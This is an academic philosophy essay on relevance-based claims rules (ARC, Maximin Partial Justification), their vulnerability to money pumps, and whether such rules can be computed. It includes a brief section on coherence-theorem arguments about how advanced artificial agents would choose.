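The last step gives each option one number and picks the option with the highest. A critic could object that this number is a global score, and so brings back the kind of reason Mann set out to reject. Mann replies that the number comes from a pairwise comparison. If each of three boxers has lost once, the judges can give the title to the one who lost least badly, and their decision still rests on fights between two boxers at a time.

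The critic could object instead to comparing reasons across different pairs, because the 1,000 that favours Injuries over Headaches and the 100 that favours Life over Injuries concern different choices. Mann agrees that we would not normally weigh such reasons against each other, but thinks we can still compare their strength. The Relevance View already needs a scale for comparing one person's gains and losses with another's, and comparing reasons across pairs requires only that scale.

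Her reply defends the coherence of the procedure but leaves open how much the procedure differs from ARC in practice. The two rules agree on every menu in which each option helps a different group, everyone in a group has an equally strong claim, and there are no ties. Let T be the option with the strongest claims and M the option that ARC selects. Then M has the largest total among the options whose claims are relevant to T's.

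The claims of all those options are relevant to one another, since none falls below the threshold set by the strongest. Their totals therefore decide the comparisons between them, and M beats all the others in this group. T beats every option whose claims are irrelevant to its own. So only M can be unbeaten, and if it is, Mann's rule chooses it at step 1.

If M loses, it loses only to options with weaker claims. All of M's claims count against those options, so M's partial justification is its full total. M beats every other option whose claims are relevant to T's. Each of these options has a lower total than M, and its smallest partial justification can't exceed that total. The remaining options lose to T and have a partial justification of zero against it. M also survives step 2, because it beats T and the other relevant options, and T beats all the rest. Mann's rule therefore selects M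 at step 5.

For uniform groups, then, anyone who finds ARC's behaviour strange should find Mann's rule equally strange. Under both rules, the chooser cures the headaches when the only alternative is Injuries, but switches to Injuries when it also becomes possible to spare one person a slightly worse injury. The headache sufferers can still make Privitera's complaint that their claims outweigh those of the injured, and that they lost because of a dying person whom the chooser did not save. Mann can reply that every option in the cycle leaves somebody with a similar complaint. But to explain why the headache sufferers' complaint is the one to override, she too must appeal to the idea that it would be especially wrong to pass over a dying person to cure headaches.

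The rules give different results when an option helps people with claims of different strengths, or when someone could end up at any of three or more levels. Mann's arguments for pairwise relevance are strongest in these cases, which include most real decisions about health spending.

### Comparing the rules

The table below leaves ties aside, and "always permits something" refers to finite menus.

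| Rule | What it permits from Life, Injuries and Headaches | Always permits something? | Picks an unbeaten option if there is one? | When can it violate contraction consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an unbeaten option | nothing | no | yes | never |
| Transitive closure | all three | yes | yes | when every option loses to another |
| Schwartz set | all three | yes | yes | when every option loses to another |
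| Narrowest margin | Headaches | yes | yes | when every option loses to another |
| Maximin Partial Justification | Injuries | yes | yes | when every option loses to another |
| ARC | Injuries | yes | no | also when an option is unbeaten |

The last column follows from the pairwise verdicts. An option that is unbeaten on a menu stays unbeaten when other options are removed, so a rule that picks it can keep picking it. The earlier proof shows that if every option loses to another, any rule that keeps the pairwise verdicts and always permits something violates contraction consistency.

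Mann's rule therefore violates the condition only where it has to. ARC also violates it where it doesn't have to. On the menu with Mixed, ARC switches from More Injuries to Mixed when Life is removed, although Mixed beat both alternatives all along. So Maximin Partial Justification has a clear advantage over ARC. It is also the only rule in the table that, in addition, always permits something, picks an unbeaten option whenever there is one, and forbids Headaches on the three-option menu.

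It is less clear that this makes it the right rule. Mann presents the partial justification test as one way among others to measure how serious a defeat is, and does not attempt a full survey. She supports it mainly by its verdicts in a few cases and by the idea that a chooser owes an answer to anyone who asks why she passed over a better option. Far fewer people have firm intuitions about six-option menus than about weighing one life against any number of headaches, so those menus give weaker support to a particular way of combining defeats.

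### Doing without comparative relevance

Mann's rule, Maximin Partial Justification, directly challenges van Gils's conclusion that relevance views work only with at most two groups of claimants. Mann still holds the view of reasons behind the rule. In the abstract of her doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), she maintains that the relevance view needs binary contrastive reasons to give plausible guidance on menus of three or more options.

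Other philosophers have tried to prevent the cycles from arising. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) replace the comparison between claims with a fixed threshold. A claim is above the threshold if it concerns something a person needs for the basic activities of a good life, such as the ability to think, move about or form relationships. Claims above the threshold are all relevant to one another, and claims below it never count against them. Death and the loss of a limb are above the threshold, while liver spots and hangovers are below it. A mild headache is above it if caused by a brain tumour, but below it if caused by eating ice cream too quickly.

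If the million headaches are the harmless sort, this view ranks Injuries first, Life second and Headaches last, and removing an option never changes the order of the rest. The cycle disappears because no number of headaches now counts against injuries. A ranking with a sharp break between kinds of harm has the same drawback. On the menu with Mixed, the threshold view selects More Injuries by 10,000 to 9,990, as ARC does. Anyone who thinks a million headaches should outweigh one additional injury will consider this a mistake.

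Liao and Lim accept results of this kind. On their view, the chooser should save one person's limb rather than give a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries. If the threshold falls between a 0.9-inch cut and a one-inch cut, she should also prevent one of the longer cuts rather than many of the shorter ones. They reply that if the longer cut is above the threshold, it must threaten something important that the shorter one does not, such as the use of a muscle. This makes the example less strange, but only by supposing that the two injuries differ in kind as well as in length.

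Liao and Lim prefer to say that claims below the threshold never oblige anyone, even when there are no stronger claims. A person who could prevent either five or ten cases of liver spots may therefore do either. Requiring the person to prevent ten would create a dilemma if each option would also save a different person's life. If the extra liver spots still decided the matter, one person would lose any chance of rescue because of a trivial benefit to others. If they did not, adding an equal claim to each side would have changed the verdict. Liao and Lim avoid this dilemma by giving up what many people would think is an obvious duty to prevent ten trivial harms instead of five when doing so requires no sacrifice.

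A more basic objection applies to any view on which the alternatives affect how much something matters. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* asks how important it is that a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people each wait a few extra minutes for a show to start. The paper denies that the answer depends on the alternative, such as whether starting on time would have meant abandoning a collapsed stagehand, because we can judge how much something matters without knowing what else could have happened. For example, a leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table, even if the leak would be too expensive to repair. So the delay must matter either enormously or very little. If it matters enormously, our intuitions about large numbers of small harms are unreliable, and we should not trust the one about the stagehand. If it matters very little, then what happens to separate people never adds up, even when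 the harms are serious.

Pairwise relevance does not depend on the answer the paper rejects. Mann's claim is about reasons for choosing one option over another, and relieving a million headaches could have the same value on every menu while giving no reason to let someone die. Muñoz's version of the cycle, with fixed numbers for each option, works this way. The harder part of the objection is that a defender who gives their relief a large fixed value has to explain why it should count for nothing against a single life. Maximin Partial Justification doesn't explain this, because it assumes the pairwise verdicts without arguing for them independently.

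## Can an agent that follows such a rule be exploited?

Each rule compared so far picks from a single menu. An agent that acts over time faces several menus in a row, and it can follow its rule correctly at every step yet end up with something plainly worse than it could have had. Philosophers call such a series of choices a money pump.

The earliest example, which Gustafsson (2022) retells in *Money-Pump Arguments*, comes from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. An academic can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She will give up $500 for the next rank, but she values $1,000 more than the difference between the highest and lowest ranks. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. The dean offers her the full professorship, then charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap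 that for the associate post, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

### A pump made of claims

A money pump against a claims rule doesn't have to involve money. Let Life-minus be an option that saves the same person as Life but also gives a bystander a headache. Life Pareto-dominates Life-minus, since the bystander does better under Life and nobody does worse. Suppose an official is about to choose Life, and someone offers her three swaps in turn.

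| Swap | Totals for the new option and the old one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Life for Injuries | 1,000 to 100 | accept |
| Injuries for Headaches | 100,000 to 1,000 | accept |
| Headaches for Life-minus | 100 to 0 | accept |

If she judges pair by pair, she accepts all three. She ends up saving the person she was already going to save, and a bystander gets a headache that benefits no one.

Privitera uses the money pump against ARC, and adds that the problem gets worse if morality requires people to do the right thing even at a moderate sacrifice, because ARC would then sometimes require an agent to make unnecessary sacrifices. In the story about the dean, the academic pays because she wants each new post. But if each swap took the official an evening's work, she would have a duty to give up three evenings, even though she could have saved the same people without giving up any.

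An agent can still be exploited if its rule is restricted to choices between two groups, a restriction Van Gils suggests in response to Privitera's other objection. Every swap in the table is such a choice, so the restricted rule still approves all of them.

### Looking ahead

The usual reply is that the official should foresee the later offers. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, quotes Frederic Schick's version, that a person who knows what is in store "need not act as if [she] wore blinders". The reply matters because a money pump proves little about an agent who just knows less than the person making the offers. In a fair test, she must be told about all the offers in advance.

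She can then use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back. If she ever holds Headaches, she will swap it for Life-minus. Swapping Injuries for Headaches would therefore leave her with Life-minus, which loses to Injuries by 100 to 1,000, so she will keep Injuries once she has it. Her first decision is then between Life and Injuries. She swaps Life for Injuries and stops there, so no one exploits her.

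Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a more persistent exploiter can get round this. The exploiter makes three offers, each time offering whatever beats the option she holds. Refusing no longer lets her keep what she has, because another offer follows. She will accept the last offer whatever it is, since it always wins its pairwise comparison. Reasoning back from there, she sees that accepting the first offer leads to Life-minus and refusing it leads to Headaches. Life-minus beats Headaches, so she accepts all three offers and ends up with Life-minus.

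This argument assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. To work out what would happen if she refused the first offer, she has to predict her later choices. But the argument implies that refusing would be a mistake, and someone who has just made a mistake might reasonably expect to make another. Dougherty points out that this problem arises at the second step, whereas Rabinowicz had thought it could arise only at the last, where it would do no harm.

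Dougherty's own money pump involves no predictions. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and has cyclic preferences among the flavours. A vendor offers to replace each pint with the flavour she prefers to it, charging a small amount for one of the trades. She prefers to make each trade whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and ends up with the same three flavours and less money.

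Dougherty regrets that the argument works only if a person's preferences between flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she already has. It wouldn't apply to someone whose preferences were cyclic over single pints but not over larger amounts. Pairwise-claims rules can't avoid the argument in this way, as an example with three districts of similar population shows. The North funds Life, the Centre funds Injuries and the South funds Headaches. An official can replace Life with Injuries in the North, Injuries with Headaches in the Centre, and Headaches with Life-minus in the South. Each swap affects only people in its own district, so nobody elsewhere has a claim in that comparison, and the verdict on it is the same whatever she does in the other districts. She therefore makes all three swaps. Together the districts still fund one programme of each kind, but there is one more headache.

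The old arrangement does not Pareto-dominate the new one, because different people get the help, but the old one is still plainly better from an impartial point of view. The official could object that she should treat the three decisions as one choice among eight packages. She would then need a rule for options that help people with claims of different strengths, which Voorhoeve's version of ARC leaves out.

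### Paying at the start

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) shows how to use backward induction without the doubtful assumption about trust. In their version of the three-option example, the official has three days to commit to one programme, and we assume that waiting does no harm in itself.

| Day | What she can choose |
|---|---|
| Monday | Life-minus, or wait |
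| Tuesday | Headaches, or wait |
| Wednesday | Life or Injuries |

On Wednesday she would choose Injuries, by 1,000 to 100. So on Tuesday she would be choosing between Headaches and Injuries, and Headaches would win by 100,000 to 1,000. On Monday, therefore, she is choosing between Life-minus and Headaches, and she takes Life-minus, which wins by 100 to 0. She could have had Life by waiting twice and choosing it on Wednesday.

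At each stage the recommended choice ends the series, so the argument doesn't assume that she would trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to wait on both Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday she would expect to choose Injuries on Wednesday, and since Headaches beats Injuries, waiting on Tuesday would not be rational. So if waiting on Monday is rational, she will take Headaches on Tuesday. But Headaches loses to Life-minus, so waiting on Monday isn't rational. The same design works for longer cycles if more days are added.

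In the version with money, each pump yields only a small payment, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need a series of about a hundred million offers, each priced one cent higher than the next, to extract a million dollars. With a claims rule, the harm can be enormous after only three days. Headaches have no weight against a life, so Life-minus would still beat Headaches if it gave a headache to a billion bystanders instead of one. The official would choose Life-minus on Monday and cause a billion headaches for no benefit.

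She might object that on Monday she cannot get Life, because she can't make herself choose it on Wednesday. Gustafsson accepts that her choice on Monday is reasonable given her preferences. His argument is against those preferences, which are why she can't rely on herself to choose Life.

### When the whole menu counts

ARC may escape this pump because it does not judge pair by pair. On Monday the official can still reach Life-minus, Headaches, Life and Injuries. If all four count as available, the claim to life makes the headaches irrelevant, and Injuries wins with a total of 1,000, so she waits. On Tuesday she can still reach Life, so the headaches still don't count, and she waits again. On Wednesday she chooses Injuries, as planned. Mann's rule leads to the same choices.

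The result changes if she drops the options she expects to reject. She knows on Tuesday that she would not choose Life on Wednesday. If she removes Life from the menu, only Headaches and Injuries remain, the headaches count in full, and she would take Headaches. On Monday her choice is then between Life-minus and Headaches, and ARC selects Life-minus, so she ends up in the same pump while still following the same rule.

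ARC's definition doesn't settle which of these menus is right. Voorhoeve's appeal to respect favours the larger menu. The dying person's claim is supposed to rule out passing him over to cure headaches when one could save him, and on Tuesday the official can save him. It would be odd if she could cancel her duty to him by predicting that she won't help him. An agent that follows ARC should therefore keep such options on the menu when it decides which claims are relevant, even though it can't sensibly plan on choosing them.

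### Options that expire

Keeping every reachable option on the menu does not help once an option is no longer available. Suppose the official has two days, and Headaches-minus cures 999,999 of the million headaches.

| Day | What she can choose |
|---|---|
| Monday | Life, Headaches, or wait |
| Tuesday | Injuries or Headaches-minus |

On Monday ARC selects Injuries from the four options, so she waits. By Tuesday Life and Headaches have lapsed, so the headaches count again and Headaches-minus beats Injuries by 99,999.9 to 1,000. She chooses Headaches-minus, although on Monday she could have cured the last headache as well without making anyone worse off.

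Gustafsson calls this way of choosing naive, because the agent pursues the best available outcome without asking whether she will later change course. Naive choice causes problems for other rules too. The voting-theory test that is stricter than the Schwartz set rules out Life-minus while Life is available. But a naive agent using that test can swap Life for Injuries and then Injuries for Headaches. Life is then no longer available, so the test no longer rules out Life-minus, and she can take it.

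If the official looks ahead, she sees that waiting will lead to Headaches-minus. She then takes Life on Monday, because the headaches don't count while saving the dying person is still an option. No option dominates Life, so this is not a pump. But she gave up Injuries, which ARC ranks above Life, only because she would not have chosen it on Tuesday.

A small change turns even this careful agent into a victim. Let Injuries-minus treat 99 of the 100 injured people.

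| Day | What she can choose |
|---|---|
| Monday | Life, Injuries-minus, or wait |
| Tuesday | Injuries or Headaches |

On Monday she foresees that on Tuesday, with Life gone, she would choose Headaches. But Life is still available on Monday, so Headaches has a total of 0, against 100 for Life and 990 for Injuries-minus, and she takes Injuries-minus. One injured person goes untreated and nobody gains, since the agent could have waited a day and treated all 100.

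This official looks ahead and considers every option she can still reach, and her choice ends the series, so she does not have to rely on herself to choose well after a mistake. Mann's rule fails in the same way, because it also selects Injuries-minus on Monday and Headaches on Tuesday.

The same design works against any rule that keeps the three pairwise verdicts and selects a single option, X, from the full menu. Let Y be the option that beats X, Z the remaining option, and X-minus a slightly worse version of X. On Monday the agent can take Z, take X-minus or wait, and if it waits, it can take X or Y on Tuesday. It would take Y on Tuesday, so on Monday it is choosing among Z, X-minus and Y. If X-minus is close enough to X for the rule to treat them the same way, the agent takes X-minus, although it could have had X by waiting. The agent can avoid this only by letting something other than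 its current and future options affect what it does, so a better way to choose from a cycle would not help.

### Control of the menu

Someone can influence an agent that follows ARC by changing which options are available, without arranging a series of trades. ARC selects Injuries if Life is available and Headaches if it is not, so a person who can add or withdraw Life decides whether 100 injured people or a million people with headaches get help.

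Suppose a company makes the injury treatment, and its bid will lose to the headache programme. If the company also offers to run the life-saving programme, its injury bid wins, and it never has to deliver on the second offer. The maker of the headache treatment would gain by getting the life-saving programme withdrawn before the decision. Neither company has to lie about costs or benefits.

An agent with a fixed ranking is immune to this kind of manipulation, so a manipulator would have to mislead it about an option it might choose or offer it something better. The manipulator's power over an agent that follows ARC is also limited. In the simple cases the rule covers, only the option with the strongest claim can change the relevance of the others. The offer must also be real or seem real, so an official can block a false one by checking whether she could carry it out, though most officials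 would see no reason to check a proposal they expect to reject.

Manipulation of this kind is not by itself a pump, because neither Headaches nor Injuries dominates the other. But a manipulator who can repeatedly add and withdraw Life can create one. Suppose the official has chosen Headaches. He adds Life and offers Injuries-minus, and she switches. He then withdraws Life and offers Headaches-minus, and she switches again, which leaves her curing one headache fewer than at the start. He can repeat this, removing another cure each time, as long as she doesn't foresee that he will add and withdraw Life.

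### Sticking to a plan

One defence is to make a plan and keep to it. Supporters such as Edward McClennen call this resolute choice. In the last two-day example, the official would decide on Monday to wait and treat all 100 injured people on Tuesday, and would do so even though Headaches would then win the pairwise comparison.

The plan prevents the loss, but the official needs a reason to follow it on Tuesday. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) describes two accounts of how an agent could follow such a plan: either she acts against her own ranking when the time comes, or forming an intention somehow changes the ranking. Neither is easy to justify for someone who cares about outcomes. The official would have to tell a million people with headaches that their claims outweigh those of the injured, but that she is treating the injured because she decided to the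 day before.

A purely pairwise agent has an earlier problem, since it can't determine which plan to adopt from its verdicts on Life, Injuries and Headaches alone. It would need a further rule, such as the voting-theory test, which permits any of the three and forbids only Life-minus.

Arif Ahmed's "self-regulation" is a weaker requirement. The agent identifies the outcomes it would accept in a single choice from everything available and, where possible, avoids any step that may lead to a different outcome. This blocks the three-day pump, because the agent would never choose Life-minus when Life was also on the menu.

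Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses chance. Translated into claims, it begins with a lottery that gives Life, Headaches and Injuries a one-third chance each. Before the draw, the agent can accept one bystander headache, whatever the result, and receive no further offers. If it refuses, then after the draw it can swap its prize for the option that beats it, causing two bystander headaches. It would accept any of these swaps, so refusing also leads to a one-third chance of each programme, but with two bystander headaches. The agent therefore accepts one headache at the start, when it could have refused every offer and caused none. Self-regulation can't prevent this, because whether the agent accepts or refuses the first offer, it ends up with something it would reject in a direct choice.

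This pump, unlike the others, needs ARC's defender to grant the assumption that equal chances of the same programmes are better with fewer headaches. ARC doesn't imply this, because it covers only outcomes that are certain, but the assumption is hard to deny.

### Remembering what has gone

A more promising defence is to let the agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available. Money-pump arguments usually rule this out by assuming what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that an option's rational status depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this assumption amounts to giving the agent no memory.

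For ARC the objection has some moral force. Suppose the official could have saved the dying person on Monday, but waited and cured headaches on Tuesday. Over the two days, she has cured headaches instead of saving a dying person, which respect for him was supposed to rule out. Letting a night go by in between seems too easy an excuse. If his claim still makes the headaches irrelevant on Tuesday, she will treat the injuries. Knowing this on Monday, she can wait and end up treating all 100 people.

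This gives her the reason that a plan alone did not, and it also protects her quite generally. If the strongest claim at the start determines which claims are relevant throughout, each outcome's total stays the same, so ARC acts as a single ranking for the whole series. With a ban on Pareto-dominated options to settle ties, an official who knows all the offers in advance cannot be exploited through them.

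The protection is weaker if options turn up unexpectedly. An official who has chosen Headaches over Injuries may learn that she could save a life, and switch to Injuries-minus. But withdrawing Life no longer makes her switch back, because she remembers that it was available. A manipulator needs a new, even stronger claim each time he wants to move her again.

If lapsed options still count, however, two officials could face exactly the same choice on Tuesday and have different duties because one of them turned down a chance to save a life on Monday. A million people would lose their relief because of what their official did the day before. The rule also has to specify when a lapsed option stops counting. Nearly every health official has at some time passed over a dying patient to help a larger group with serious injuries. If that patient's claim counted forever, the official could never again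 give any weight to a headache. The natural limit is a single decision, such as how to spend one budget, but an exploiter could then try to divide one decision into several.

This kind of memory does not protect an agent that judges only in pairs from the three-day pump, because the agent takes Life-minus on Monday, before any option has lapsed.

### Wise choice

Kollin and colleagues defend a different theory, bracketing, for people who cannot tell what the long-run effects of their actions will be. Bracketing sets aside those whom an action might affect in unpredictable ways and bases the decision on the rest. Who gets set aside depends on which two options one is comparing, much as the relevance of a headache does, so bracketing can also produce cycles.

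Their example has two people and two possible states of the world, and the chooser has no idea how likely each state is.

| Option | First person, in either state | Second person, in one state or the other |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 or 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 or 2 |
| c | 0 | 10 or 20 |

Option c beats a because it has a higher total in both states, 10 to 4 and 20 to 12. Between a and b, the second person is better off with a in one state and with b in the other, so bracketing sets that person aside, and a beats b because it is better for the first person. For the same reason, b beats c. So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

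Kollin and colleagues base their reply to the three-day pump on Rabinowicz's idea of wise choice. An agent first rules out any plan that it would at some point have reason to abandon, and then chooses among the plans that remain. To decide what counts as such a reason, they use only the ordinary ranking by total value, which leaves some pairs unranked but contains no cycles. In the pump, the agent can reach c, which ranks above both a and the worsened version of a, so it rules out ending with either. This leaves b and c, and bracketing selects b. Since the first step removes every plan that would give up value for nothing, no series of offers can pump the agent.

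The agent does sometimes choose against bracketing's verdict. Under bracketing, the worsened version of a beats b, yet the agent turns it down and ends up with b. Kollin and colleagues answer that the ranking by total value should take precedence, because bracketing was meant to extend that ranking to hard cases, not override it. They also suspect their proposal may give the wrong advice about when to gather information.

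A claims rule can't use all of this answer. Bracketing extends a substantial theory of value and gives that theory's verdicts priority, but ARC doesn't extend such a theory. ARC rejects total well-being as a guide in the cases that make ARC distinctive. The only ranking without cycles that every defender of ARC accepts is Pareto dominance, which doesn't settle the choice between Life, Injuries and Headaches.

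Pareto dominance would still be enough to stop the pumps that end in a dominated outcome. In the three-day example it removes Life-minus, and ARC or Mann's rule can then select Injuries from what remains. But when options expire, the official has to choose Injuries on Tuesday against her rule's verdict for that day's menu. Excluding dominated plans means she must not end up with Injuries-minus, but it gives her no reason to turn away the million people with headaches on Tuesday, so she needs resolve or memory to do that.

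### What a pump proves

Defenders of money-pump arguments say it doesn't matter that health officials are rarely offered programmes in the order needed to exploit them. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis on the Dutch book, a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs, in which a bettor accepts bets that together are certain to lose money. Lewis remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". He thought the point of the argument is that the victim has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

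In a 2013 article, Gustafsson applied this to cyclic preferences without an exploiter. An agent who has to choose once from a three-option cycle will prefer some other option to whatever it chooses. Its preferences therefore fail to guide its choice, whether or not it faces a series of trades.

Levy replies that this follows only if preferences between pairs also determine the agent's preferences among three options, and they may not. A person may prefer one option to another when only those two are available and reverse that preference when a third is available, as happens under ARC. So the official who chooses Injuries from the full menu has no reason to regret it. The single-choice argument is therefore an objection to an agent that has only pairwise verdicts, but not to ARC or Mann's rule.

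The examples with expiring options are harder to dismiss in this way, because they depend on the feature Levy points to. ARC treats the full menu differently from the pair, and the official loses when the full menu shrinks to the pair. The official could also lose this way without an exploiter, through ordinary deadlines, as when a funding round closes or a patient dies while a committee deliberates.

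Gustafsson relies on two principles to get from a possible loss to a flaw in the preferences. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. A defender of a moral rule has some room to resist the second principle. A duty to keep promises can lead to bad results when a clever person arranges the circumstances, but few people conclude that there is no such duty.

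But the dominated outcome poses a distinct problem for claims-based views, which hold that a choice must be justifiable to each person it affects. In the three-day pump, the bystander can ask why he has a headache when nobody is better off for it. The official can only answer that if she had not given him one, she would have gone on to cure a million headaches and let someone die. This answer appeals to her own later conduct, which was up to her. The injured person she leaves out when she takes Injuries-minus can make the same complaint, with much more at stake.

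Besides identifying a practical risk, the pumps show that a claims rule needs an account of how earlier options bear on later choices. But an official who remembers the options she has passed over can keep ARC's verdicts and avoid the loss, so the pumps don't show that the rule must be replaced by a complete ranking.

### Artificial agents

Researchers in AI safety have often used pumps to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. They argue that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values it assigns to outcomes. Since advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies, they conclude, such agents will maximize expected utility. If this were right, no advanced agent could follow a pairwise-claims rule.

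In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviews the results people cite and finds that none proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that one can represent an agent as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. It does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch-book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

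The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions that an agent might not satisfy. Thornley mainly disputes the argument for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and would still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But its preferences never force it to do this. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that an agent with transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, provided that it knows its future offers and reasons backward.

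Cyclic preferences don't meet that condition, which matters in the three-day pump. An agent with the policy turns down Life-minus on Monday by waiting. The policy then rules out Headaches on Tuesday, because the agent judges it worse than Life-minus, and Injuries on Wednesday, because the agent judges it worse than Headaches. The agent has to choose Life. Life is better than Life-minus, so the policy stops the pump, but only by making the agent choose Life over Injuries against its own pairwise verdict. If an agent had turned down all three options in the cycle, the policy would leave it nothing to choose.

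Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails. The money pump against cycles doesn't need that assumption. It uses only the strict preferences in the cycle and a slightly worse version of one option. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation without acting against any of them, but an agent with a cycle of pairwise verdicts has to override some of those verdicts or let its past choices affect them.

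Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the AI safety argument is a prediction, so they need different evidence. To prove that an agent's preferences are at fault, a money pump must work even if the agent knows every offer in advance. A working system rarely knows this, so it could be exploited by even the simple pump with three swaps, and it matters little to the owner whether bad preferences or ignorance caused the loss. But a system that keeps a complete record of the options it has declined is better placed than most officials to take them into account in later choices. A money-pump argument cannot settle whether designers would build such a system or training would produce one.

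## Can a search procedure find what the rule recommends?

Money-pump arguments assume that the official knows what her rule recommends from each menu. But she has to work that out, and with thousands of possible programmes, she may be unable to consider them all together.

Whether an agent can optimize by a pairwise-claims rule depends on what optimizing means. In a strong sense, an agent optimizes if it scores every option with one fixed function and chooses an option with the highest score from every menu. In a weaker sense, it only needs a way to compute the right choice from each menu, and an option's score may change with the menu. Any choice function can be optimized in the weaker sense, because we can score an option 1 on the menus from which the rule permits it and 0 on the others, and maximizing that score reproduces the rule. The weaker sense is therefore of interest only if the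 agent can calculate the scores without already knowing which options the rule permits.

### Arrow's test for a fixed ranking

Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with showing in 1959 that choices come from a fixed ranking when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if two menus both contain x and y, and the agent may choose x from the first and y from the second, then it may also choose x from the second. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, states the theorem for a choice function that covers all finite menus and permits at least one option from each. Such a function always selects the top-ranked options in some complete, transitive ranking if and only if it satisfies the weak axiom.

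One direction is easy, since anyone who chooses from the top of a ranking satisfies the axiom. To prove the other, we rank x at least as high as y whenever the agent may choose x from {x, y}. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The agent may choose at least one option from {x, y, z}. By the axiom, if it may choose z, it may also choose y, and if it may choose y, it may also choose x. So it may choose x. The axiom then implies that it may choose x from {x, z}, so x ranks at least as high as z and the ranking is transitive. Similar reasoning shows that the agent's choices from larger menus are the options at the top of this ranking.

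ARC fails the test because it selects Injuries from the full menu but Headaches from {Injuries, Headaches}. The axiom would require it to permit Injuries from the smaller menu as well.

Giving up transitivity would not help. Border uses the same pattern, with x chosen from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}, as an example of choices that no relation between pairs of options can explain. If x is at least as good as everything on the larger menu, it is at least as good as y, so the agent should also be allowed to choose x from {x, y}. A cyclic relation can reproduce ARC's three pairwise verdicts, but no relation can reproduce both those verdicts and ARC's choice from the full menu.

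Economists call choices "rational" when some such relation explains them, but Border warns that this is a technical use of the word. Someone so afraid of odd numbers that they would take $2 over $1,001 still counts as rational in this sense. ARC's failure means that no fixed function explains its choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices are sensible.

### A score for each menu

ARC does optimize in the weaker sense. Write V(x, S) for the value of option x on menu S:

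V(x, S) = the total strength of x's claims that are relevant in S.

ARC selects the option with the highest V. When each option helps a separate group whose members have equally strong claims, V is the sum of the group's claims if each is at least 1/100 as strong as the strongest claim on the menu, and 0 otherwise. The minimum strength that counts is therefore 1 when Life is available and 0.1 when it is not. As Mann notes, global relevance allows this kind of scoring, but pairwise relevance does not.

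The official can compute V by going through the options twice, first to find the strongest claim and then to add up the claims that reach the bar. One pass is enough if she keeps notes. Suppose she reads Headaches, then Injuries, then Life. After two options, Headaches leads by 100,000 to 1,000, but she has to keep Injuries in her notes because Life then raises the bar to 1, which eliminates Headaches, and Injuries beats Life. She can safely forget an option only when its claims fall below the bar or when another option has a larger total made up of claims at least as strong.

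The work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of options. Mann's own rule, applied as written, starts by comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 options. In these simple cases, Mann's rule selects the same option as ARC, so the official could use the quicker method for both.

ARC needs more memory than a ranking. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant (2011) models a chooser who reads a list one option at a time. He measures a rule's complexity by the number of memory states it requires, and proves that among rules whose choice does not depend on the order of the list, following a fixed ranking requires the fewest. With three options, a ranking requires two states, because the chooser can stop on reaching the top option and otherwise has to remember only whether the middle one has appeared.

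By the same count, ARC needs five states for Life, Injuries and Headaches. The chooser has to distinguish between having read nothing, Life without Injuries, Injuries alone, Headaches alone, and Injuries together with Headaches. Once both Life and Injuries have appeared, it can stop and choose Injuries. Salant also mentions R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's example of a diner who follows one ranking if the menu includes frog legs and another if it does not. Life has the same role as the frog legs, since its presence determines which ranking of Injuries and Headaches applies.

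Five states take little memory. The bigger problem is that the official can no longer reuse scores. If she recorded 100,000 for Headaches last week, when no life was at stake, she cannot use that figure for Headaches on a menu that includes Life. Two colleagues who have examined different menus also cannot simply compare their best scores.

### Searching a menu in parts

Most practical searches consider only part of the menu at a time. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, axiomatized path independence, the condition that makes this safe. Choice is path independent if an agent can split a menu into parts, choose from each part and then choose among the winners, with the same result however it splits the menu. In symbols, c(A ∪ B) = c(c(A) ∪ c(B)), where c(A) is what the agent may choose from menu A.

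ARC violates this condition. If the official compares two options at a time, the one she leaves out of the first comparison wins, so she may end up choosing Life, Injuries or Headaches, but ARC selects only Injuries from the full menu.

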